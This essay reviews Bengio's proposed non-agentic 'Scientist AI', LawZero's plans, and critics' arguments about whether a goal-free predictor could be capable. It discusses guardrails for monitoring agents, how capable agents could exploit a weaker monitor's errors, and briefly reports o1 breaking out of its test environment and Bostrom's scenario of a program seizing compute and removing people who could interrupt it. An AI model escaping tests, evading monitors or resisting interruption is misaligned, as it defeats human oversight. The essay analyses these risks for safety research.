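The argument that the Predictor will be accurate depends on two claims. More computation should bring its predictions closer to the posterior, and more data should bring the posterior closer to the truth.

The data can identify a correct causal model only if at least one is among the candidates. This is fairly easy to accept, because the candidates include programs of any length. New data must also keep adding information about the world, and the mechanisms behind future events must already have operated in the past. That last condition is safest in physics and harder to check for something like the public's response to an unprecedented technology.

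Where the condition holds, Bengio thinks a model that has learned the underlying causes should cope better than an ordinary text predictor with situations unlike its training data, because those causes mostly stay the same when surface details change.

On computation, the analysis focuses especially on overconfident answers. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails if it gives a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90. Such failures provably become vanishingly rare as training continues, assuming that the Predictor converges to the posterior on almost all the questions it will receive. The proof takes only a few lines because any such failure is an error of more than 0.05, and the assumption already implies that errors of that size become vanishingly rare. Whether a real network would converge this way is an empirical question that the proof does not settle.

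The result also covers only typical questions. An attacker would look for the rare ones on which the Predictor is still overconfident, and the authors exclude such attacks from their argument. For ordinary errors, they propose a safety margin. If estimates are nearly always within 0.01 of the posterior, a guardrail that must keep a risk below 0.03 can require an estimate below 0.02. Setting the margin requires a measure of how large the errors are, which the authors leave to future work.

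They also argue that the system would keep the abilities of language models under the new format. The rewriting adds information about who said what and removes none, so in principle the system could still predict ordinary text if asked how probable each possible next word is. They have not verified that current training methods can achieve this.

### What the design still lacks

The 2026 paper lists requirements for the rewriting step but does not include a working method. In the interview, Wiblin suggested that existing language models could label who said what and pick out well-established facts, and Bengio replied that the plan was to build a rough early version of this. Much of the work would be routine, but some claims are nested. A newspaper may report that a ministry said that a survey found something, and the program would have to keep the three claims separate. Bengio and colleagues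 expect occasional errors and would use quality checks to catch them. A systematic error would be more serious, because the Predictor has to treat anything the program marks as fact as true, even if the program is wrong.

Exact Bayesian inference is also intractable because no computer could sum over every causal model the prior allows, so the network can only approximate the result. The paper defines the loss by the properties it should have, and does not say how much data or computing power a given level of accuracy would take. Its claims about accuracy hold in the limit as both grow, so they give little indication of how accurate a system of any particular size would be.

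The theory also requires developers to train the Predictor from scratch. They could instead continue training an existing language model on rewritten data, which would be much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees would no longer apply. Bengio thinks that this might work well enough in practice and that the results could persuade others to pay for the full version.

### What LawZero has built and tested

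LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded, is mainly responsible for turning the theory into a system. It grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded. When LawZero (2025) announced its launch on 3 June 2025, it had more than 15 researchers on its technical team and support from several philanthropic donors.

The most substantial result so far is theoretical. Bengio presented a set of requirements for the design in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The full paper, which followed in July, reports no experiments and lists tests of the rewriting step and of the Predictor's caution as future work.

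The paper does cite one experimental study, by a team from LawZero and elsewhere led by Damiano Fornasiere, on whether existing language models recognise noise that researchers add to their internal activity. Bengio and colleagues mention it as a sign that models might be able to tell when they are in training. The study is relevant to the diagnosis, but it does not test Scientist AI.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. In the first, it would train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion adjustable parameters, and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and measure whether deception falls as training goes on. Either could show whether the method helps at that scale, but neither would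 produce a system that both meets all the theory's conditions and competes with the leading models.

Early on, the researchers found that most openly available models score worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data. Bengio attributes this to developers having tuned the models too closely to the tests. Further training may also have damaged some of the models' real abilities, and researchers cannot tell the two explanations apart from the drop in scores alone. LawZero therefore needs a better way to measure ability before it can show that its own method preserves it.

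Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional magazine article dated November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for agents such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

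## How capable would it have to be to matter?

How capable a predictor must be depends heavily on the job. Bengio and colleagues named three jobs in 2025: helping human scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping researchers work out how to build a safer superintelligence.

### Helping scientists

Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle in which scientists collect data, form competing theories, design an experiment to distinguish between them, and start again with the results. Scientist AI would propose the theories and experiments, and people would do the laboratory work. It would favour experiments with a high information gain, the average amount by which the result would reduce uncertainty about the theories.

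Suppose a crop is failing, and the Predictor considers a fungus and a mineral shortage equally likely. A fungicide would revive the plants with probability 0.9 if the cause is a fungus and 0.1 if it is a shortage. The information gain from testing the fungicide is

1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits,

where 1 bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely theories and 0.47 is the average uncertainty left after the test. Weighing the plants would gain nothing if both theories predict the same weight.

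For this job, the predictor only has to make better suggestions than the scientists would have come up with alone. It doesn't have to match the best agents, or even be general. Bengio and colleagues point out that most research stays within one field, so a narrow system might be enough for now. A chemistry laboratory, for example, would benefit from a system that is good only at chemistry.

The hope is to accelerate science dramatically, which would take more ability. Suppose a project takes ten months, two spent on thinking and eight on running experiments. A predictor that did all the thinking instantly would save only two months. If it also chose experiments so well that the team needed half as many, it would save another four. A predictor only slightly better than the scientists at choosing experiments would therefore add little.

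Success here would do nothing directly about dangerous agents. It could, however, affect whether people are willing to do without them.

### Checking agents

LawZero plans to start with the guardrail. TRT World quotes Bengio as saying the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, and the same condition appears in the 2025 paper.

Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, expected powerful agents to defeat the weak monitors that companies use today, because a more capable agent could find a weaker guardrail's mistakes. Companies could use a leading agent as the monitor instead, but it might be as deceptive as the agent it monitors. He argued that a non-agentic predictor could avoid both problems, because predicting harm requires a good understanding of consequences but no goals.

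He later told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail needs less computing power than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm. This is hard to reconcile with "at least as smart", unless he means only that the guardrail must be as good as the agent at foreseeing the harm the agent's actions could do. On that reading, a guardrail for a trading program would need to predict what could crash a market at least as well as the program does, but it would not need to be able to make money. However, he also agreed with Wiblin's estimate that building an equally capable Scientist AI to monitor an agent would roughly double the computing cost.

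The required ability also keeps rising. In his 2025 talk, Bengio cited a finding by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, that the length of tasks the best systems could complete was doubling every seven months. Anthropic put the figure at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). A guardrail that matched current agents but did not improve would, a year later, be checking agents that handle tasks about three times as long at the seven-month rate, or eight times as long at the four-month rate.

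A weaker guardrail could still help. Wiblin understood that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, which makes little sense if the company doesn't trust the model. He suggested that even a much less intelligent system would be useful as an independent judge. Bengio agreed, and said that an early guardrail would reduce the risks somewhat and allow more time to develop the ambitious version. *AI Safety* presents Scientist AI as one part of a wider set of safeguards, so other checks might catch some of what it misses.

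A guardrail that can estimate its own uncertainty can also block any action it cannot assess, which makes it safer but less useful. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, nearly all harmless. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 1 per cent, people have about 100 cases to review. If it blocks a fifth because its estimates are too uncertain, people have 2,000 to review, and the operators will be tempted to switch it off. Bengio agreed with Wiblin that early versions would suit fields such as banking, where companies may accept less ability in return for reliability.

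### Is judging easier than devising?

If judging an action took less ability than devising it, a guardrail could be less capable than the agent and still do its job. Mathematical proofs are a clear example of work that is easier to check than to produce. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but once someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean, a fairly simple program can check every step, however clever the author was. This works because the rules completely define a correct step, and the proof contains everything the program has to check.

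Judging is much harder when a highly capable AI writes the code for its own successor. Bengio worries that such code would be too complicated for people to read or understand fully. The reviewer has to rule out every flaw, because an author with bad intentions needs to hide only one. The reviewer also has no complete definition of "harmless" to check the code against. Tests help, but they cover only the situations the testers thought of. The reviewer may need to know almost as much as the author to work out what an unfamiliar design will do. Bengio's condition seems about right here, although it is stricter than necessary for checking a formal proof.

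Many everyday actions fall between these cases. If an agent proposes a software patch that corrects a spelling mistake on a web page, the guardrail can approve it easily, but a patch that changes how a hospital stores its records needs much more analysis. In both cases the guardrail has less to work out than the agent did, because it only has to judge whether the patch is likely to do serious harm, not whether it is the best one available.

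Operators could make agents easier to judge by requiring them to work in small steps or to justify their actions in a form that is simple to check. But they would then give up actions that only a very capable system can evaluate, and those actions may be why they wanted a superhuman agent.

Judging becomes harder still if the agent has learned to exploit the guardrail's errors. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial contest is "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. He proposes that the same developer train the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's weaknesses. A company that adopts the whole design can do this, but LawZero plans to start by offering a guardrail for other companies' finished agents, where joint training isn't possible. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that more research was needed to establish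 whether a guardrail could guarantee safety around a powerful agent, especially one that hides its goals.

### Helping to design safer superintelligence

Bengio and colleagues would also use Scientist AI to study whether and how a superintelligent agent could be designed to be assuredly safe. They prefer a non-agentic system for this because an untrusted agent might propose a design that serves its own goals, with flaws people cannot detect.

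For this job, the predictor would have to be capable as well as honest. An honest predictor that understood the subject poorly might give a probability near 0.5 to every question that mattered. The predictor would probably have to be at least as good as the best human researchers, since they have not been able to answer these questions. It would also have to forecast how systems more capable than itself would behave.

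Whether the predictor must match the best agents depends mostly on timing. Bengio thinks companies are on course to have untrusted AI systems design the next generation of AI. If those systems are much better at AI research than the predictor, they may produce a superintelligence before the predictor has an answer.

A moderately capable predictor could still find mistakes. It would need to find only one serious flaw to reject a proposed design, and people could often confirm that flaw themselves, but it would have to rule out every serious flaw to approve one. It might therefore steer people away from bad designs long before it could recommend a good one. A convincing argument that safe superintelligent agents are impossible would also be valuable, as a strong reason not to build them. The most dangerous result would be a mistaken approval that people acted on.

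Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training a full-scale Scientist AI from scratch would cost billions of dollars. At the time, LawZero had raised about US$35 million. It has since secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, but a full-scale system would still need a larger backer.

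### What about everyone else's agents?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set a more demanding standard. They ask whether a safe system would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that as computers improve and knowledge spreads, more groups become able to build a dangerous AI, and a single such AI could kill everyone. A developer that builds a safe but weak system removes the danger from its own laboratory but does not stop the other groups. Yudkowsky concluded that someone must perform a "pivotal act", an action that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He thought that no AI that is safe because it is weak could perform one. He also rejected the idea that people could ask an AI for a plan and check it before carrying it out, because he thought they could not check any plan powerful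 enough to achieve a pivotal act.

A hypothetical example shows why the other developers matter so much. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If a safe alternative persuades eight of them to stop, the risk falls to about 10 per cent a year, but over ten years the remaining two would still have a 64 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

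None of the three jobs meets this standard directly. A guardrail protects people only from the agents it is attached to, and Bengio accepts that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that a safe superintelligent agent might be needed to defend people against a rogue one, since treaties cannot eliminate the risk. If so, non-agentic AI would be a step towards a safe agent rather than a permanent alternative to agents.

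Bengio and colleagues also argue that companies and governments keep taking risks because they fear losing to less careful competitors, and that people would give up less by agreeing to limits if they could get many of the benefits of AI safely. Suppose a government values what agents could do for its economy at 100. Under a ban without safe alternatives, it loses all 100. If safe systems provide 70 of that, it loses only 30, and a rival has less to gain by cheating. Governments could also more easily require proof of safety once someone had shown that a competitive system could provide it.

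On this argument, the predictor doesn't have to stop anyone, because governments would do that. But it has to provide enough of what people want from agents, which may be difficult if they want a military advantage. Governments would also need to verify that others were keeping to the agreement, and Bengio says there is too little research on how to do this. He has continued to campaign for political measures alongside his technical work, including through an appeal reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026).

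In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also call for an international agreement, one that would halt the development of more powerful AI. They do not make this conditional on a safe alternative, so they disagree with Bengio more about how much a new kind of AI can contribute than about whether limits are necessary.

| Job | Required ability | What failure would look like |
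|---|---|---|
| Helping scientists | Better than the scientists at choosing what to test, in at least one field | Laboratories waste money on poor experiments or ignore the advice |
| Checking agents | About as good as the agent at foreseeing harm, or less where actions are easy to check | The guardrail approves a harmful action, or blocks so many harmless ones that operators switch it off |
| Helping to design safer superintelligence | At least as good as the best human researchers, on questions they have not been able to answer | People build a dangerous system that the predictor wrongly judged safe, or the answer comes too late |
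| Making limits on agents easier to agree | Good enough to provide much of what people want from agents | Companies and countries keep building agents for the advantages that the safe system lacks |

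## Why do critics say that an AI without goals would be too weak?

Most of the jobs proposed for a non-agentic predictor involve unsolved problems, and critics doubt that a system without goals could become capable enough to help. Some say it would learn too slowly because it could not choose what to learn from. Others argue that finding a good plan already amounts to pursuing a goal, or that new knowledge comes only from acting and seeing what happens. A 2025 theorem also seems to link understanding to agency, but it supports the critics less than it first appears to.

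### Learning from data it did not choose

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be worth more to their users than Karnofsky's tool AIs and will also be more intelligent.

The economic half of the argument starts with users, who mostly want results rather than advice. A driver who opens Google Maps wants to get somewhere, and the directions are only a means. Waiting for a person to approve each step also limits how fast a system can work. If human approval takes up half the time a trading firm spends on each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed. Eventually the person may become the weaker partner. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the human players at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square,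 increasingly decided the games.

The argument about intelligence starts from the premise that a learner gains much more from some data than from others, and that some calculations are more useful than others. A system can learn to choose well among them, for example by picking which examples to study, deciding how long to think about a question, or asking for a particular experiment. It will then learn more from the same effort than a system that takes whatever people give it. So even a system meant only for prediction would predict better with some agency.

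Choosing each test based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a chemical kills cells in a dish above some concentration between 0 and 1,000 units, and a laboratory wants to find that limit to within one unit. Testing concentrations at random would take on the order of a thousand tests. If the laboratory always tests the midpoint between the highest concentration it knows to be safe and the lowest it knows to be deadly, ten tests are enough, because each one halves the remaining range.

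Gwern also points to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Self-play exposed it to positions that never appeared in the human games. A program trained only on human games can respond badly to moves so poor that no person would make them.

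The essay also gives what it calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can do anything a tool can by refraining from other actions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Gwern also accepts that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

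However, much of what the essay counts as action is not agency in the sense that Bengio and colleagues use. Its examples include attention mechanisms, which let a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input, and networks that spend more steps on harder questions. Neither needs a preference about the world, and consequence-invariant training allows both. Developers could also automate the choice of a predictor's architecture, as long as they select the version that is most accurate on a fixed dataset. The only real doubt is about choices that involve collecting new data from the world.

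The trivial proof is also weaker than it looks. It compares the best possible systems rather than those people could build on a given budget, and it doesn't establish how large an agent's advantage is. If most of an agent's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, its advantage over a predictor would be fairly small, though only results from trained systems can settle how small. The proof also assumes that an agent can act as a tool, but a real agent with its own goals might not set them aside to answer a question honestly.

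One of the essay's own examples suggests that the extra ability can be hard to separate from the danger. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what people would watch next, then introduced a system trained by reinforcement learning. A lead researcher described this as YouTube's biggest single launch improvement in two years, partly because the system could lead users towards a different state rather than recommend what was already familiar to them. A pure predictor would have been worse at leading users in this way, but many people would prefer that.

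The economic half of the objection is harder to answer, and LawZero's plans partly support it, since its first product would be a guardrail for agents rather than a replacement for them. The guardrail would at least remove the delay of waiting for a human. If an automatic check made each decision take 10 per cent longer, a firm would keep about 91 per cent of its speed. That may be acceptable to a bank processing loans, but not to a trading firm that competes over microseconds.

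### Finding a plan is already a search

Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky in 2012 was about what would have to happen inside a tool AI. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that checks every possible action and reports the one that scores best. Yudkowsky objected that this sketch skipped the hard parts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A hard problem has far too many possible plans for any program to check them all. Even route-planning software ignores most of the possible routes.
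2. The program therefore has to steer its search towards plans that are likely to achieve the goal.
3. In a new field, nobody can tell the program how to steer. It has to work this out for itself, which takes original research.
4. A system that can do all this is already organising its work around an outcome. Leaving out the last step, in which it carries out the plan, removes little of what makes it an agent.

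Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check exactly whether a sequence of moves solves it, so predicting a plan's outcome is easy. Yet people took about 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that can solve every position in 20 or fewer. A machine that was better at this than humanity would have to do computer-science research and write its own code. Designing a drug or a new kind of machine would be harder still, because nobody can calculate the results exactly.

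He also doubted that the tool could explain its plans. A full justification of one move by the chess computer Deep Blue would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Users could insist on plans they can understand, but they would then lose the plans whose justification is too long for a person to follow. And a program that picks explanations for their effect on the user's beliefs is choosing its outputs for their outcomes.

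In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that AIs tend to become more driven and agent-like as developers train them to be more effective. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. But OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to solve problems, so the incident is weak evidence about systems that weren't trained that way.

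*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason why a tool might end up being used as an agent. Suppose a user asks an AI for the best plan that uses only the resources the user has. The AI is one of those resources and may be the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act. A user who refuses will have to settle for a worse plan.

Yudkowsky seems right that solving hard problems takes directed search, but a search can have a direction without a preference about the world. A program that looks for a proof drops lines of reasoning that don't lead to the theorem. Its standard of success applies only to formulas and doesn't rank one state of its surroundings above another. The same is true of a search for a short solution to the Rubik's Cube. A good deal of mathematics is this kind of search, and so is looking for theories that explain data people have already collected.

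This answer can fail if the program also plans how to run its own search. In a passage of *Superintelligence* quoted by Gwern, Nick Bostrom warned that such a program might decide to acquire more computing power and get rid of people who could interrupt it. Even a search for a proof would then have consequences its designers never intended. This could happen only if the program could consider actions outside the mathematics. Its designers can restrict it to formulas, but it would then lose whatever it might have gained by managing its own resources.

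Plans for the real world are harder, because a plan to stop an epidemic is good only if it would have good effects. Bengio's group would leave the search for plans to the scaffold and have the Predictor estimate what each plan would lead to, which mainly addresses safety. A simple scaffold might search badly, and it would never find the best plan if nothing proposed it. The Explainer could suggest promising steps, much as it could suggest an outline for a proof. But it would learn to do so by finding statements that help to explain data, whereas developers can train an agent directly on which steps led to success in long tasks. If the agent's suggestions were much better, developers would be tempted to train the Explainer in the same way, and the design would lose part of what distinguishes it from an agent.

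### Knowledge beyond the human record

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI will need to learn from its own experience, meaning data that an agent generates by acting and observing the results. David Silver worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman at the most important ones. They add that AI developers have used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong system, and that those data don't contain new theorems, technologies or scientific discoveries.

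Human ratings don't solve the problem, because raters cannot reward a good idea that they fail to recognise. In one of the critics' examples, an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it may reject an excellent one. It would be better to reward the system based on what people say after eating the cake.

The critics' main technical example is AlphaProof, which won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

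They also imagine AIs trained on the thinking of earlier periods. An AI trained to reason like people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits. One trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds. An AI that cannot do the same would become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

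This is a strong argument against relying on imitation, but Scientist AI is supposed to weigh people's claims against measurements rather than imitate them, so in principle it could reject a theory that everyone held. It would still need the measurements, and Silver and Sutton are right that new data have to come from the world, since no amount of reasoning about ancient texts would have revealed quantum mechanics.

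The system that learns from the data need not be the one that collects them. Astronomers have learned a great deal about stars without acting on them, and a theoretical physicist may never run an experiment. Laboratories could run experiments and add the results to the Predictor's data. Much of what AlphaProof did might work this way too, because Scientist AI is meant to accept proven theorems and the outputs of programs as facts. The Predictor could estimate which proof attempts are most likely to succeed, ordinary code could try those, and the results could become new data. It is unknown whether this would work as well as AlphaProof's reinforcement learning.

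Some critics also argue that a system that only observes can never learn what causes what. Suppose people who sleep badly are more often depressed. Bad sleep may cause depression, depression may cause bad sleep, or something else may cause both. More surveys of the same kind may never settle which, but a trial that improved some people's sleep could.

That goes too far, because a predictor could learn a lot about causes from the human record, which already contains the results of many interventions, from clinical trials to cooking. It could also draw on the order of events, since causes usually come before their effects, and on people's statements about what caused what, which are often right. On questions that remain open, it could keep several theories in play and recommend a trial to distinguish between them, but somebody would have to run the trial.

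This dependence on people slows some fields much more than others. If people take a week to review a proposal for a three-year drug trial, the work takes about 0.6 per cent longer. If they take ten minutes to review a change to a program that runs for one minute, each round takes eleven times as long. Silver and Sutton accept that experience in the physical world comes slowly, and that drug trials will take time however good the AI is. Their argument is therefore weakest in fields like medicine and strongest in software, which is a problem for Bengio's proposal because much of AI research is software.

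### A theorem about agents and world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. This model is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a robot may have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0 always matches the best possible chance, and one with δ = 0.5 always has at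 least half of it.

Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then work out the environment's rules. If an action leads to a certain state with probability P, the error in the estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with probability 0.5 and a perfect agent that can handle goals of 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent can handle 5,001 steps, the limit falls to 0.01. For an agent with δ = 0.5 and goals of 51 steps, the limit is 0.14. So even a mediocre agent must know a good deal if it can pursue goals that take many steps.

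The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can pull an unreliable lever ten times, and must choose between aiming for at most six successes and aiming for more than six. Its choice shows which goal it considers easier to achieve. Repeating the choice with other numbers shows where the robot switches goals, which gives an estimate of how often the lever works.

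A second theorem in the paper shows that agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action do not need a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see their whole environment, and also to less capable agents.

The theorem shows that a generally competent agent must have a world model, but not that only agents can have one. Similarly, every qualified pilot has learned some meteorology, but people can learn meteorology without becoming pilots. The theorem therefore doesn't support the argument that an AI without agency will lack understanding.

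The theorem also doesn't imply that a system has to pursue goals to learn a world model. When Richens and colleagues tested their method on a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained the agent on records of random actions. Although those actions weren't chosen to achieve anything, the records contained enough information for the agent to pursue long goals fairly well. Random actions soon reach every state in such a small environment, but an agent may learn very little from them in a harder one. Gwern observes that a robot arm moving at random might never grip an object, so its records would contain no successful grips to learn from.

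In some respects the theorem helps Bengio's case. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough to work out how to achieve any well-defined goal well, without further interaction with the environment. A good enough predictor would therefore already contain the knowledge needed for planning, although something would still have to search for the plan. They also conclude that building a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate world model, and possibly much harder. Developers of general agents must therefore also solve the problem Bengio wants to solve, and may face further ones.

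However, a guardrail might need knowledge that a competent agent lacks, because it has to know about rare disasters, while an agent can do well at its goals without knowing much about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, a perfect agent that handles 51-step goals could still be wrong about that probability by as much as 0.006, about six times its actual value.

The paper also partly supports the critics. Richens and colleagues expect that an agent will have to keep learning as it acts if its environment is too complicated to model well in advance, and that it can learn only as fast as it can interact with the world. A predictor would face the same limit, and would also have to wait for someone to carry out its suggestions.

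### Choosing an experiment by calculation

Bengio and colleagues claim that a predictor's probabilities are enough to design good experiments, so science does not need agents trained by reinforcement learning. They would compare experiments by information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty. For two equally likely theories and an experiment with two possible results, it is

gain = H(result) − average of H(result given each theory),

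where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures, in bits, the uncertainty about an event with probability p.

In the example of the failing crop, the fungicide test (experiment A) had a 0.9 chance of a positive result for a fungus and 0.1 for a mineral shortage, and gained 0.53 bits. Suppose experiment B checks the leaves for spots, and comes out positive with probability 0.6 for a fungus and 0.4 for a shortage. Before the experiment, a positive result has a probability of 0.5, so H(result) is 1 bit and the gain is only

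1 − H(0.6) = 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 bits.

A is about 18 times as informative as B. A positive result from A raises the probability of a fungus from 0.5 to 0.9, while one from B raises it only to 0.6. If the researchers repeated B on separate plots, positive results would have to outnumber negative ones by six before the probability passed 0.9.

The calculation involves no trial and error, and the system gets no reward for what happens in the field. It also shows that a learner can get much of the benefit of choosing its own data, which Gwern attributes to agency, by calculating which data to collect and having someone else collect it. In the earlier example of the chemical and the cells, testing the midpoint each time gives the highest information gain, so a predictor could recommend the same ten tests that an agent would choose.

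Even in this simple case, the formula leaves out cost. If A cost £1,000 and B cost £10, the researchers would do better to start with several rounds of B. The calculation also depends on which theories the researchers list. If a virus is killing the crop and neither theory allows for one, the fungicide test will still appear to be worth 0.53 bits, and its result may make the researchers confident in a false explanation. An agent with the wrong theories has the same problem, but may notice sooner because it sees the results of everything it does.

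### Is the choice itself a form of agency?

A system that recommends A over B does so because people would know more after A. That makes it mildly goal-directed by the definition Bengio and colleagues use. It favours a world in which people have settled the question, but it doesn't favour a fungus over a shortage as the answer, so it has no reason to distort the result.

Bengio and colleagues would also use what they call a reward to train an experiment generator, a network that proposes an experiment more often the more information it should provide. They would use generative flow networks, which Bengio had suggested in 2023 for proposing explanations. The reward is calculated from the Predictor's own probabilities, not from what happens after someone runs the experiment. A proposal would therefore earn nothing extra for misleading the laboratory or leading people to buy more computers.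 This fits consequence-invariant training, even though the generator favors some proposals over others.

Even a mild preference for informative experiments can lead an AI to propose terrible ones. For example, the most informative way to test whether a dam would survive a flood is to flood it. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the guardrail check proposed experiments. They also mention that the system might propose tampering with its own sources of information, and they would exclude such proposals from the experiments it may consider.

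The preference becomes stronger when the system plans several experiments ahead. Suppose a disease has two equally common strains, and epidemiologists want to know whether two towns have the same strain or different ones. Testing one town yields no information about this, because under either theory that town is equally likely to have either strain. Testing both towns settles the question and yields a full bit. A system that looks only one experiment ahead would therefore have no reason to test either town. To find the answer, it would have to value the first test for what it makes possible later, which is how agents use subgoals.

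In this example, the designers could avoid the problem by treating both tests as one experiment. But in a long research programme, nobody can list the useful combinations of tests in advance. Each extra step of planning makes the system better at research and also more like an agent whose goal is knowledge. There is no obvious point at which it becomes such an agent, though choosing the next experiment from a list seems about as harmless as choosing a route on a map.

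If developers keep retraining the predictor on the results of experiments it recommended, its past answers will affect its future data. That need not give it goals, as long as they judge each new version only on its accuracy. But if they kept whichever version had led to the most discoveries, as a company under pressure might well do, they would be selecting the system for its effects on the world, which consequence-invariant training rules out.

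### Can anyone afford to search for experiments?

Comparing two experiments is quick, but real laboratories have far more options. A chemist who can use any of five amounts of each of 20 ingredients has about 95 trillion possible mixtures. Planning ahead is even harder, because if there are 100 possible experiments, each with two possible results, a sequence of three could unfold in eight million ways.

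Evaluating even one experiment can take a lot of work when there are many theories. Bengio and colleagues propose to do it with simulated results. The system samples a theory according to its probability, then samples a result that the theory predicts. It takes the logarithm of the result's probability under that theory divided by its probability averaged over all the theories. For experiment A, this comes to 0.85 bits when the result is the one the theory favours and −2.32 bits when it is not. The average is

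0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits,

which is the information gain. Individual samples vary so widely that it would take about 9,000 of them to estimate the average with a typical error of 0.01.

Nobody could do this for trillions of mixtures. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train a second network to estimate the gain directly from a description of the experiment, using simulated results from a limited number of experiments. The generator would then learn from these quick estimates which experiments to propose. Most of the computation would go into training the two networks, and each proposal afterwards should need fairly little.

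But a search for high estimates also finds overestimates. Suppose 10,000 proposed experiments are all worthless, and the network's estimates are typically wrong by 0.1 bits in either direction. The best-looking one will appear to offer about 0.4 bits, nearly as much as the fungicide test. The generator reduces this problem somewhat by spreading its proposals over many promising experiments instead of always taking the top one. The system can also run the full simulation on a short list before anyone pays for laboratory work. But if the Predictor's own probabilities are wrong, further simulation will repeat the error.

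Whether the search is worthwhile depends largely on how much time and money it would take to run the experiment instead. A drug company could sensibly spend thousands of dollars on computing to choose a better trial when the trial will cost millions. A programmer who wants to know which of two changes makes code faster can test both in a few seconds, and would usually learn more from that than from an elaborate forecast.

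## What do existing systems show about ability without goal-seeking training?

There is no known comparison between a leading AI trained only to predict and an equally large one trained to pursue goals. The available evidence is indirect, and each kind answers a narrower question. Specialised scientific predictors show how accurate a system can become without goals, but only at one well-defined task. Studies of language models before and after reinforcement learning isolate what that training adds, but they mostly use small models and questions with checkable answers. Tests on long tasks and unfamiliar games show what the leading systems can do, but developers trained all of those systems partly with rewards, so the results don't show how well a system trained only to predict would have done.

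### Scientific predictors

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 mainly to match some 170,000 known protein structures. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules.

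Weather forecasting is a similar case. DeepMind trained GenCast (2024) on four decades of weather data and tested it on a later year. It was more accurate than the leading European ensemble forecast on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures, such as the temperature at a given height several days ahead.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that great ability always requires goals. However, both systems had a precisely defined target and a huge number of solved examples that other people had spent decades collecting. Neither has to decide what to investigate or which of many plans deserves attention, and critics think a predictor would lack the ability to make such choices.

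### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

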